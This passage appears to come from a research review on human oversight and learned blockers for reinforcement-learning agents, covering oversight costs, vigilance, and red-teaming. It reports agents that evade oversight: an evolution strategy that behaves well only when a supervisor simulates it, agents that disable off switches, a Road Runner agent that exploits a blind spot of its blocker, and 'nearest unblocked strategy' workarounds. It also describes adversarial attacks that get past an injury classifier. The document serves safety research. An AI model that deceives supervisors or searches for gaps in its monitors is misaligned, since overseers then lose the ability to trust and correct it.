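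The proofs require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so the overseer must sometimes let it continue. One schedule that satisfies the proof leaves the agent alone with probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ on its $n$th visit to a state. By the 10,000th visit to a dangerous state, that probability has fallen to 1%, but the agent will have acted freely there about 200 times. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover irreparable harm. Safe interruptibility is therefore useful when interruptions are a nuisance, such as carrying a robot in from the rain, but it gives no guarantee for a blocker that must stop every catastrophic action.

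### Which algorithms work around an overseer

Langlois and Everitt extend the analysis to other kinds of modification and compare four algorithms: Q-learning, virtual Sarsa, empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy. Virtual Sarsa updates with actions drawn from the agent's own policy, while empirical Sarsa updates with the actions that are executed. The evolution strategy tries variations of whole policies and keeps those that receive the most reward.

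In one test, an agent can do a task in simulation or in reality, and can exploit a flaw in the reward in both. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 more. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real attempt, with a penalty of 3. The table also includes two small grid worlds. In one, the agent can disable its off switch. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, which makes many of its later actions random.

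| Algorithm | Behavior when a supervisor simulates its policy | Reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw, is stopped | −3 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, exploits the flaw, is stopped | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation, exploits the flaw there | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Behaves properly in simulation, exploits the flaw in reality | 3 | Yes | No |

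In the supervisor test, each algorithm reached the same behavior in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most because it found policies that deceived the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable here despite their low reward, because their failed attempts make the flaw obvious. Both algorithms assume that their future actions will always go through as chosen. In the whisky world, the same assumption is harmful because it keeps an agent from learning to avoid damaging itself.

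Q-learning ignores a block only if the agent records the action that was executed. If the agent records the action it proposed, the block becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning adapts to it. HIRL records the proposed action because it attaches its penalty to that action, so using Q-learning would not make its agent ignore blocks.

Recording executed actions would not have solved the Road Runner problem either. With Q-learning, the agent might not have learned to look for places where the blocker failed. But dying at the right moment raised the score, and the agent would have learned this from any death that got past the blocker. It would then have valued dying and kept proposing it. An agent trained with an algorithm that ignores blocks has no reason to evade the blocker, but it keeps any reason it had to cause the catastrophe.

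### What an agent should learn from a rescue

Interventions in robotics can last longer. When a robot is about to fail, a person often takes over the controls for a while, and developers train the robot on the correction. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as common practice and points out that restoring a robot's old software doesn't repair an object it has broken.

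Imitating human corrections, the obvious way to learn from them, can teach an agent the wrong behavior. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment instead of learning to avoid such situations. The paper's method gives the action just before each intervention a reward of −1 and every other action 0. Reinforcement learning then lowers the value of earlier actions that led to the intervention. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that makes an intervention certain ten steps later has a value of about −0.9.

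This works even if the person rescues the robot clumsily, as long as they intervene at the right times. In one simulation, a robot hand had to turn a pen, and the simulated expert scored only about 10 on a scale where a strong reference policy scores 100. Luo, Dong and colleagues' method scored 64 when the expert intervened because the robot's action looked worse than the expert's own, while a method that imitated the corrections scored 29. When the interventions came at random times, their method scored only 28, so most of the useful information was in the timing. In a physical test, a robot arm overseen by a person learned in about 20 minutes, including resets and pauses, to fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

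The robot received no reward for the task itself, only a penalty for needing help, so it would have had no incentive to avoid any kind of mistake the overseer failed to notice.

*TORL-VLA* (2026) deals with the opposite error, which is giving the robot credit for a person's success. Suppose a robot grips a latch badly, a person takes over, and the person closes the latch. The episode ends in success and earns a reward. An ordinary value estimate passes some of that reward back to the bad grip. The remedy is a second value estimate that stops at the takeover. For a short sequence of $K$ actions in an unfinished task, its target is, in simplified form,

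$$y = R - c\,m + (1-m)\,\gamma^K Q_{\text{next}}.$$

$R$ is the reward earned during the sequence, $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the estimated value of what follows, and $m$ is 1 if a person takes over next and 0 otherwise. The penalty for an intervention, $c$, was 1. With $K = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a bad grip that earns nothing but is followed by a situation with an estimated value of 0.9 would ordinarily get a target of about 0.81. If a person takes over, the new target is −1.

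The robot still uses the ordinary estimate to improve at the task. The second estimate adds a penalty only when the robot's choice looks worse than what the pretrained controller it started from would have chosen. When a person takes over, the robot also learns to imitate them, so it can copy the rescue without treating the mistake that led to it as a success.

The complete system placed a cup in 30 of 30 trials, closed a latch in 29 and moved an egg in 30. Without the second estimate, it succeeded in 26 to 28 trials per task. The difference on any one task could be due to chance, but the system also learned the latch task more slowly. In situations that had led to takeovers, the trained robot's choices averaged −0.27 on the second estimate, compared with −1.00 for the original actions. This shows that the robot moved away from actions that scored badly on that estimate, but not that a person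 would have intervened less often. The method assumes that people reliably take over when the robot is about to fail.

### Whether to penalize blocked actions

In all of these methods, an agent that receives a penalty for an intervention can avoid the penalty either by no longer doing dangerous things or by doing dangerous things that the overseer doesn't recognize.

Suppose an agent would gain $G$ from a catastrophe, receives a penalty $P$ whenever the blocker stops it, and could instead take a safe action worth 0. If the blocker misses with probability $m$, an attempt is worth

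$$mG - (1-m)P,$$

which is positive when $m$ is greater than $P/(P+G)$. With $G = 5$ and $P = 20$, an attempt pays off only where the blocker misses more than 80% of the time. With $P = 495$, it pays off only above 99%. But no penalty is large enough for a situation in which the blocker always misses, because there the agent never receives it. A larger penalty leaves the agent with fewer profitable catastrophes, and those that remain are the ones the blocker is worst at detecting. The Road Runner agent ended up with one of these in the top right corner of the screen.

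Dropping the penalty makes blocking much harder. In the formula, any chance of a miss then makes an attempt worthwhile, and even an agent with nothing to gain has no reason to stop trying. If the Pong agent had kept proposing a catastrophic action once every 166 frames, as it did at first, it would have made about 96,000 attempts in 16 million frames. A blocker that misses one in 10,000 would have let about ten through. Because the agent learned to make far fewer attempts, the same blocker would probably have let none through. An agent that never learns to avoid catastrophic actions also depends on the blocker permanently, and becomes dangerous as soon as someone removes the blocker or replaces it with a worse one.

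For most tasks, the penalty therefore seems worth keeping, especially when the agent gains nothing from the catastrophe, as in Pong. When the agent does gain something, developers could also penalize the catastrophes that get past the blocker. HIRL penalized only the attempts that the blocker recognized, so a Road Runner agent that found a gap in the blocker kept the extra points. Subtracting more than those points for every lost life would have removed the incentive to use the gap, and in Road Runner lost lives can be detected immediately. An email assistant's developers, however, may not learn of a leak for weeks, if ever, and until then the assistant keeps any reward from the leak.

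## How many human hours blocking takes

In HIRL, a human has to watch every action until the blocker has enough examples to take over. For Pong, this took Saunders and colleagues about four hours. They estimate that the same blocker would have taken 110 days of continuous watching if the agent had already known to avoid the forbidden zone. The time required depends mostly on how often the agent proposes something catastrophic, because the human has to watch all the safe actions in between.

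### The time-cost formula

Let $t_{\text{human}}$ be the average time the human needs to judge one observation, and let $N_{\text{all}}$ be the number of observations in the blocker's training data. The human's total time is then

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times N_{\text{all}}.$$

The blocker needs some number of catastrophic examples, $N_{\text{cat}}$. If one observation in every $\rho$ is catastrophic, the human has to judge $\rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$ observations to collect them, so

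$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

In Pong, the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. Multiplying these gives 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of human time.

Once the agent had learned to stay away from the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Saunders and colleagues considered what would have happened if they had started with such an agent, perhaps one trained earlier on a similar game. Developers might still want a blocker for it, since they can't be sure that its caution will carry over to the new game. Only $\rho$ changes in the formula, but the total human time rises about 600-fold.

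The table adds two rows for an email assistant. Their inputs are invented, but they show how quickly the hours add up when each judgment takes 10 seconds.

| Case | Seconds per observation | Observations per catastrophe | Catastrophes needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, new agent | 0.8 | 166 | 120 | 4.4 |
| Pong, agent that already avoids the zone | 0.8 | 100,000 | 120 | 2,667 |
| Email assistant, clumsy (invented) | 10 | 1,000 | 120 | 333 |
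| Email assistant, careful (invented) | 10 | 10,000 | 120 | 3,333 |

At 40 hours a week, the second row is about 15 months of work, the third about two months and the last more than a year and a half. Several people could finish sooner by each watching a separate copy of the agent, but the total hours would stay the same. The estimates in the email rows are probably too low, because 120 examples were enough for a rule as simple as "stay above this line" but would hardly cover the many ways an email can do serious harm.

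The formula also leaves out the time needed to check that the blocker works. The test described earlier, for a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, needs about 30,000 new catastrophic proposals, or 250 times as many as the Pong blocker learned from. If a human had to label them, the test would take about 1,100 hours at the rate at which the new agent proposes them, or 76 years of continuous watching at the experienced agent's rate.

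### Dangers the agent takes a long time to reach

In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a building full of rooms, many of them with ledges. Saunders and colleagues consider a case where walking off a ledge and dying counts as a catastrophe. They estimated in 2017 that deep reinforcement learning might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. The human would have to watch until then, even if the agent had already attempted many falls in the first few rooms.

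Reviewing 100 million frames would take a person about 2,800 hours even at 0.1 seconds per frame, the assumed limit of human speed. That is roughly a year of eight-hour days with no days off. At the 0.8 seconds per frame measured in Pong, it would take more than 22,000 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work.

The estimate depends on how slowly the agents of that time explored. An agent that reached every room in 1 million frames would cut the total to 28 hours at the faster pace. But Montezuma's Revenge has a fixed set of rooms, and Saunders and colleagues expected the problem to be worse in more varied environments, such as Minecraft. An email assistant encounters new customers, contracts and disputes for as long as it works, so nobody can say when the human has seen enough cases.

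### Why a safer agent makes the blocker more expensive

The two Pong estimates imply that a more data-efficient agent can increase the human's work, because it soon learns to avoid catastrophes and stops producing the examples that the blocker needs. Saunders and colleagues point this out, but add that such an agent can also reduce the work in a game like Montezuma's Revenge by reaching the dangers sooner.

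HIRL causes part of this problem. Its penalty for blocked actions is useful once the blocker has taken over from the human, but it slows the collection of examples while the human is still watching. Starting from imitation has the same drawback. An assistant that has learned from a careful secretary's mail will propose fewer dangerous actions, so the human will need longer to collect enough examples.

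Xu and colleagues dealt with this in their simulated control tasks by hiding the penalties for catastrophes while the human was labeling, so that the agent would not learn to avoid obstacles too soon. They also sometimes started the agent next to an obstacle. Both measures lower $\rho$.

Making an agent attempt catastrophes more often while a human is the only safeguard does not by itself make a miss more likely over the whole training period. The blocker needs the same number of examples either way, so the human has to stop the same number of attempts. If the human misses one attempt in 1,000, the chance of at least one miss over 120 attempts is about 11%, whether the attempts take four hours or four months. Starting an agent right beside a danger does add a risk, because the human has less time to react.

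### Reducing each part of the cost

The Pong overseer spent 0.8 seconds on each observation and could at best have cut that to about 0.1, an eightfold reduction. Xu and colleagues report about 0.1 seconds because the human only had to see whether the agent was touching an obstacle. Harder judgments, such as those that require reading a contract, would take longer.

**Catastrophes needed.** Watching time falls in proportion to the number of examples the blocker needs. Saunders and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the human could explain what made each blocked action catastrophic. Suppose an explanation takes 30 seconds and halves the number of examples the Pong blocker needs, to 60. For the new agent, watching time falls from 4.4 hours to 2.2, and the explanations add half an hour. For the agent that already avoids the zone, the same half hour of explanations saves 55 days of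 watching. So explanations should save the most time where catastrophes are rare, provided that the blocker can learn from the explanations.

The number of **observations per catastrophe** is the largest factor in every row of the table, and it can vary by a factor of hundreds on a single task. An agent could explore aggressively at first, or train in a simulator to seek out catastrophes, so that it finds the dangers long before it masters the task. The human could also take breaks when the agent is far from any danger, but then a program would have to decide when the human is needed, and it must never be wrong about a new kind of catastrophe. Xu and colleagues suggest using old records that already contain catastrophes. For instance, a company could label its past email disasters instead of waiting for an assistant to repeat them.

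### What model-based agents saved

Two groups have used model-based agents to reduce the human's work.

Prakash and colleagues had a human oversee 1,000 steps, which would take about 13 minutes at the pace of the Pong overseer. On their island world, they compared blockers trained on data from a model-based agent with blockers trained on data from a model-free agent.

| Steps the human oversaw | Accuracy, data from model-based agent | Accuracy, data from model-free agent |
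|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78% | 57% |
| 750 | 85% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 86% |

The blocker trained on model-based data reached 78% accuracy with half as much human oversight as the model-free one. Most of the difference was in false alarms, because nearly all of these blockers caught at least 96% of the catastrophic moves. After 500 steps, 53% of the moves that the model-free blocker flagged were dangerous, compared with 69% for the model-based blocker.

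The better data may not be due entirely to the agent's model. The model-based agent began with 50 episodes of random exploration, and the human oversaw only the first 25. Random movement takes an agent into many different situations, including dangerous ones. A model-free agent that moved at random during the same period might have produced equally good data, but the experiment did not test this.

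Human labeling took Xu and colleagues about 3 hours for the puck and robot-arm tasks and about 5 hours for the four-legged robots. At 0.1 seconds per label, that is 108,000 to 180,000 labels, compared with about 20,000 for Pong in a similar time. The human could label that fast because the agent's learned model predicted whether a moving puck could still stop. This division of labor seems good for catastrophes that require early action, since the human's part stays easy. However, the model must predict well near the danger, and all five tasks were simulations with a single, clearly visible kind of obstacle.

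### How robot researchers spend human time

People who train robots often take over the controls when something goes wrong, and several groups have measured how much intervention a robot needs. Their figures are much lower than the extrapolations above, but they usually measure something else.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, proposed giving the robot a budget for human help. Their robot learns by imitation and decides for itself when to hand over control. It does so when the situation looks unfamiliar or when it estimates that it will probably fail. The researchers define the burden on the human as

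$$B = C_{\text{switch}} \times (L + I),$$

where $C_{\text{switch}}$ is the expected number of handovers per episode, $L$ is the time lost in each handover and $I$ is the average number of actions the human then takes. In a simulated task of placing a ring over a peg, their method averaged 0.88 handovers and 43.6 human actions per episode. An older method, SafeDAgger, averaged 3.89 handovers but only 19.8 actions. From these figures, the new method is less of a burden if each handover costs the human more than about eight steps. For someone who has to stop other work and find out what the robot is doing, it probably does.

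The developer sets a target share of time steps for requesting help, 1% in these experiments. The robot then asks for help in the 1% of situations that look most unfamiliar and the 1% that look most likely to fail, compared with those it has already encountered. It actually asked at 1.15% of steps because of unfamiliarity and 0.79% because of likely failure. In a test with 10 people, each in charge of three simulated robots, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with this method and 5.1 when people had to watch all three and decide when to step in.

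This kind of budget is suitable when mistakes are minor, such as a robot dropping a ring, but not when they could be catastrophic. It sets how often the robot asks a human, regardless of how many situations are dangerous. If 3% of situations could end in catastrophe and the robot asks about 1%, at least two thirds of the dangerous ones get no human check.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which an operator watches a real robot arm and corrects it with a hand controller. Most tasks, such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard, took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. The operator stepped in often at first and less as the robot improved, until the intervention rate reached 0%. The trained robots succeeded in 100 of 100 trials on each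 task, while robots trained to imitate the same amount of human data succeeded in about half of trials.

The corrections were mainly meant to speed up learning. When the researchers replaced them with about ten times as many demonstrations, the success rate fell to 48% for inserting the memory card and to zero for assembling a car dashboard. Safety came mostly from a separate low-level controller, which limited the robot's movements so that even random actions would be safe. An intervention rate of zero therefore means that the robot no longer needed help with the task. It is weak evidence about rare disasters, since even 100 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of about 3%.

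To make learning both fast and safe, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch, with no reward except what the robots could infer from a person's takeovers. Training for each task took 2,000 steps at five steps per second, or about 7 minutes of human supervision, and finished within 15 minutes.

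The trained robot passed all 20 tests in which a person suddenly appeared in front of it. It avoided a person walking nearby in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 9 of 20 for a robot trained only by imitation. This is impressive after 7 minutes, but in the other two trials the robot either hit something or got stuck. If hitting a pedestrian counts as a catastrophe, the robot still needed a human supervisor.

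In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated drone to land. The drone first learned by imitating a person, who then watched it fly and took over when it went wrong. This method needed 32% less human data on average than demonstrations alone.

By October 2026, researchers had also trained a program to decide when to step in. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a scheduler that can let the learning robot continue, steer it back toward a successful demonstration, or run a prepared plan for the task. The scheduler also occasionally withholds help for a while to test how well the robot does alone. On five tasks with a real robot arm, people controlled 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% when the same researchers ran HIL-SERL on those tasks.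 The new system also succeeded in 90% of trials, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL.

Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task. On the longest task, people controlled 0.3% of the steps, or less than half a minute. But automatic assistance and people together controlled 56% of the steps on average. Someone or something also has to supply the prepared plans. The robot never succeeded without them on the two tasks where the researchers tried removing them.

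The scheduler is designed for efficient learning, since it learns from success at the task and from the burden of helping. A human who could override everything remained responsible for safety, and had to keep watching in order to step in. Most of these overrides came early on, when the untrained robot got into unsafe situations. The 0.77% includes only the time a person spent in control. It excludes the time spent watching, which the HIRL formula counts and which could still be up to 131 minutes for the longest task.

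| Work | Human time or share of steps | Main purpose of the human's interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues, Pong | 4.4 hours, every frame | Safety |
| Prakash and colleagues | Up to 1,000 steps | Safety |
| Xu and colleagues | 3 to 5 hours | Safety |
| Hoque and colleagues | Requests at about 1% to 2% of steps | Learning with less burden on the human |
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | Usually 1 to 2.5 hours of training, with interventions falling to 0% | Speed of learning |
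| Peng, Liu and Zhou | About 7 minutes | Both |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.77% of steps in control | Safety, with routine help automated |

Robots can now learn useful skills with minutes or hours of human attention, far less than Saunders and colleagues feared for complex games. But these robots repeated a narrow task in front of a person, and could usually try again after a failure. None of these studies trained a blocker to stop nearly every instance of a rare disaster after the person left.

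### People are bad at watching for rare events

The formula assumes that the human catches every catastrophe. In Pong, the new agent proposed a catastrophic action about every two minutes of watching, which is often enough to keep a person alert. The experienced agent would have proposed one about every 22 hours, so a person watching it in eight-hour shifts would see nothing to block in about 70% of them.

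Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, when Mackworth tested radar operators. According to *Underload on the Road*, a review of research on partly automated driving, people who watch for infrequent signals get worse at detecting them over time. Most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, and performance then levels off for the next 30 to 90 minutes. The decline is more likely when the signals are rare and the task is undemanding. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* also lists infrequent critical events as a cause, and describes people in this state as easily distracted and drowsy.

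An overseer of a self-driving car has much the same job. *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018) describes a study in which Greenlee, a psychologist, and colleagues had 22 young adults supervise a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. The participants had to judge whether vehicles stopped at intersections were positioned safely, because the car's automation could not detect that hazard. The resulting paper, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, found that their performance declined much as it does in traditional vigilance tasks, and that the work was stressful.

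The participants were not professional safety drivers, who have training and more at stake, and nobody could be hurt in the simulator. Both differences may make the decline look worse than it would be on the road. But 40 minutes is short compared with a working day or 110 days, so the decline could also be worse in practice.

Frequent breaks may not be enough to keep an overseer attentive. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* measured drivers' brain responses and found that attention can drop early in automated driving, apparently because the task seems undemanding. Two people watching at once would catch more if they didn't both lose attention at the same moments, but this doubles the hours. In software, developers could mix in staged catastrophes so that the overseer has something to block every few minutes. Developers could also measure how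 many of these the overseer misses, though a person might learn to recognize the staged ones.

When the human misses a catastrophic action during the human phase, the catastrophe happens and the action enters the blocker's training data with the label "safe". If the human misses 5% of the 120 catastrophes in the Pong example, six occur and the blocker gets six mislabelled examples. In a real task, noticing the harm at least alerts people to the wrong label.

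Correcting labels takes much less time than collecting them. In Road Runner, the corrections that made the blocker much more reliable took about 7% as long as the oversight. A person could not reread all 12 million observations from the 110-day example, but could review just those where the trained blocker disagrees with the label. If the two disagreed on one observation in 1,000, the review would take under three hours at 0.8 seconds per observation.

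## Catastrophes the blocker has never seen

A blocker trained on perfectly accurate labels can still miss a catastrophe that its examples didn't prepare it for. The catastrophe may be so rare that the human collected few examples of it. It may be new, because the agent reaches new situations as it improves. Or the agent's search for reward may lead it to catastrophes the blocker fails to recognize.

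All three could happen to the email assistant. Suppose it sends a contract to the wrong Dr. Lee once in 50,000 emails. An overseer who checks 100,000 emails will find about two examples, which is very few for training a classifier, but checking more emails would provide more. Now suppose the assistant does so well that the company lets it negotiate prices. It can then promise a customer something the company can't deliver. It had no chance to do this as a beginner, so the blocker would have no example of such a promise, however long the overseer had watched.

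The second case is distribution shift. Saunders and colleagues suggest handling it with several periods of human oversight, so that the human can label new behavior as it appears. In robotics, Lin and colleagues let the program that decides when to intervene keep learning alongside the robot, though a person remains as a safety backstop. A blocker that keeps learning could suffer catastrophic forgetting, as an agent does, so developers would have to keep training it on the old examples too.

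An agent that gains from a catastrophe can make even a very good blocker useless. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 ways to leak a price list and the blocker recognizes 999 of them. While the assistant is equally likely to try each one, the blocker misses 0.1% of attempts. Once the assistant has learned which one works and uses only that one, the same blocker misses every attempt.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

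Alignment researchers call this last problem the nearest unblocked strategy, after an article of the same name on Arbital, an online encyclopedia. The article considers an agent whose decision rule ranks some option $X$ highest. If developers add a penalty meant to exclude $X$, the agent may next choose whichever option is most like $X$ without triggering the penalty.

The article's example is an AI with the goal of making people happy. Each penalty the programmers add works as written, but the AI keeps finding plans the penalties don't cover. It first plans to give people heroin, and when the programmers penalize that, it switches to cocaine. After they penalize every known drug, it considers inventing a new one. After they forbid it to drug people by force, it plans to pay humans to do so, and later to run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin voluntarily.

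An agent can get around a block without any hidden desire to cause harm. An earlier version of the text, preserved in an edit history on LessWrong, explains that blocking the highest-ranked solutions moves their nearest neighbor to the top. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the banned behavior probably earned a high reward, since the agent was attempting it. Similar behavior will often earn nearly as much.

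According to Arbital, the problem arises when the agent searches for whatever serves its goal, there are too many similar options to list, and developers can't specify exactly what they value. In tic-tac-toe, a programmer who bans the center square can check every other square for one that works the same way. Pong is nearly as simple as tic-tac-toe, but Road Runner is more complex, and the agent playing it found a way to die that the blocker didn't recognize.

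A commenter on the article objected that reasonable developers would not build a system that maximizes a stated goal while avoiding a list of bad methods, because such a design would fail for many other reasons. The author suspected that advanced agents would end up maximizing something over a wide range of options regardless of what their designers intended.

HIRL is somewhat better than the design they were arguing about, because a learned blocker generalizes. After seeing examples of heroin, it might also block cocaine. But according to the article, a set of human-labeled examples probably can't cover every bad option, and the Road Runner result supports this. The commenter's objection therefore applies here too, and developers should not use a blocker to fix a reward function that rewards catastrophes.

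Arbital recommends approving a limited set of strategies instead of banning a list of bad ones. An email assistant might be allowed to send only certain kinds of message to certain people, with everything else blocked by default. This protects against unfamiliar catastrophes but causes many more false alarms, and the approved set has to grow whenever the assistant takes on new work.

### What a perfect test score proves

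Suppose developers test a blocker on $n$ catastrophes that it didn't train on, and it catches all of them. If its true miss rate is $m$, the chance of this result is $(1-m)^n$. The usual 95% confidence bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n = 120$, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 2.5%, or 25 misses in 1,000 attempts. If developers held back only a fifth of Pong's 120 labeled catastrophes for testing, they would have 24, and blocking all 24 would support an upper bound of only about 12%.

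The calculation assumes that later attempts resemble the tested ones. Suppose 5% of later attempts are of a kind the test didn't include, and the blocker misses half of those. Another 25 of every 1,000 attempts then get through, and a larger test of the old kind would never reveal the problem. If the agent searches for gaps, the share of unfamiliar attempts can also grow as training continues.

Even without any such shift, random testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that decides one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive a car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying. By the formula above, 95% confidence would take about 300 million miles without an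 accident.

### Learning about danger from a few environments

Kenton and colleagues studied how well an agent avoids a familiar danger in environments it hasn't seen before. Their simplest environment was a five-by-five grid with one lava square and one goal. They trained agents on a limited number of layouts, then gave them a single attempt at each new layout, with no further learning. In the harder version, the agent at first saw only the area around it and had to explore to find the goal.

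This is a mild form of distribution shift, because the rules and the danger stay the same and only the layout changes. Yet a standard deep Q-network that behaved perfectly on its 1,000 training layouts walked into lava on new ones.

Two simple changes each significantly reduced catastrophes, even with few training layouts. The first was to train nine networks from different random starting points and average their value estimates, so that one network's mistake was less likely to decide the move. The second was to add a blocker trained on simulated accidents.

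In CoinRun, a harder environment, the researchers trained five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels and combined them by voting on each action or averaging their action probabilities. Neither method significantly reduced falls into lava compared with a single agent, though there was a slight improvement with 10 levels. The researchers suspect the reason is the delay between a fatal jump and the landing, whereas in the grid the catastrophe immediately follows the bad move. They report no test of the blocker in CoinRun, so these results are only indirect evidence about blocking.

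They then asked whether the five agents could at least predict a fall. Each agent estimates how much reward to expect from the current state. The researchers combined the average of these estimates, $\mu$, with their standard deviation, $\sigma$, which measures how much the agents disagree:

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma.$$

$U$ triggers a warning when it crosses a threshold. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each part of $U$ counts. On 1,000 new levels, including the disagreement improved predictions of a fall on the next step for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead and less for agents trained on more levels.

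In CoinRun, disagreement was most informative one step before the lava, which is usually too late because the character is already in the air. It could be more useful where an agent can still avoid the danger at the last step.

### Searching for the failures first

Developers can find the blocker's gaps before an agent does by hiring a red team, a group of people who construct dangerous examples that the blocker might miss. For an email blocker, the team would write harmful messages, and for a self-driving car it would stage dangerous driving on a closed track or in a simulator. Developers then train the blocker on the examples it misses, and the team tries again.

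A red team can also prepare the blocker for catastrophes that the agent can't cause yet. For example, someone could write the email with the impossible promise months before the assistant is allowed to negotiate. But a red team covers only the catastrophes its members think of.

Uesato and colleagues automated part of the search to measure how often trained agents failed in two simulations, one of driving and one of a humanoid body that had to stay standing. The humanoid agent fell only about once in 110,000 episodes. It is hard to learn to predict failures from so few examples, so they used failures from earlier in training, when the agent was worse and fell more often. From these, they trained a neural network to predict how likely the agent was to fail from each starting condition, such as the shape of the track or the posture of the body. They then drew many starting conditions and ran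 the agent only from the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.

| Median or typical cost | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find one failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find one failure, guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
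| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, guided testing | 750 | 15,000 |

The median reduction in episodes was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Including the time to train the prediction network (5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid), the search was still 27 and 61 times faster, respectively. The last two rows give the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, 95% of the time.

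Testing unusually dangerous cases can still give an accurate overall failure rate. Suppose 1% of the email assistant's catastrophic proposals involve contracts, and the blocker misses one in 100 of those and none of the others. Its overall miss rate is then 1 in 10,000. Random testing would need about 10,000 catastrophes to find one miss, while testing only contracts would need about 100. Multiplying the 1% miss rate by the 1% share of contracts gives the correct overall rate. But a contracts-only test won't find any misses outside contracts. Uesato and colleagues therefore test dangerous-looking conditions more often, keep some chance of testing all the others, and weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling.

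They also tried replaying the situations in which the agent had failed during training. This often took much less testing than picking situations at random, but it found no failures for one of the five humanoid agents. That agent had learned to handle the replayed situations but still failed in others.

Random testing also made it hard to tell good agents from mediocre ones. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, 36 never failed in random tests, so those tests could not rank those 36. The version chosen using guided testing was more than three times as reliable as the typical choice from random testing.

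Developers could adapt the method to blockers by training weaker ones on fewer examples and recording where they fail. This would work only if the final blocker had similar weaknesses, an assumption Uesato and colleagues also make about agents. Their search stays within the kinds of situation the agent trained on, so it works well for rare catastrophes but does little about new kinds.

### A classifier for injuries in stories

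In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a red team to test a blocker for text. A language model received three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The researchers counted any injury to a character in the new sentence as a catastrophe. A classifier scored each proposed sentence, and the system discarded any that scored too high and generated another.

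The red team attacked in three rounds, and the researchers retrained the classifier after each. First, contractors wrote by hand injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. The language model GPT-3 then paraphrased those passages. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The three rounds added almost 19,000 training examples.

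Afterwards, the classifier was harder to fool. Contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a passage that got past it, up from 13 minutes for the original classifier. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

The attacks made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. In a test of 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries, the original and final classifiers each missed two. The researchers point out that their best and worst classifiers differed by a single passage. Even with a test this large, the true miss rate is quite uncertain, since two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 390.

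The classifiers had low miss rates largely because the system used a very cautious threshold. It rejected any passage that scored above about 0.2%, including roughly a quarter of harmless ones. These false alarms did little harm because the model could always write another sentence, and human raters saw no significant loss of quality. Blocking a quarter of harmless emails would do much more harm, and a car in traffic can't keep proposing maneuvers until one is accepted.

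Four months after the paper, Redwood Research, where the team worked, published a more critical assessment. Redwood wrote that the project "fell well short" of its aim of building a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. Random sampling still turned up failures. One researcher using the attack tool took about 40 minutes to create a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

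Redwood's explanations are useful to anyone who red-teams a blocker:

- The contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious. They therefore wrote mostly borderline cases, such as a vague reference to a throat slit the day before, and the classifier got little practice on blatant ones.
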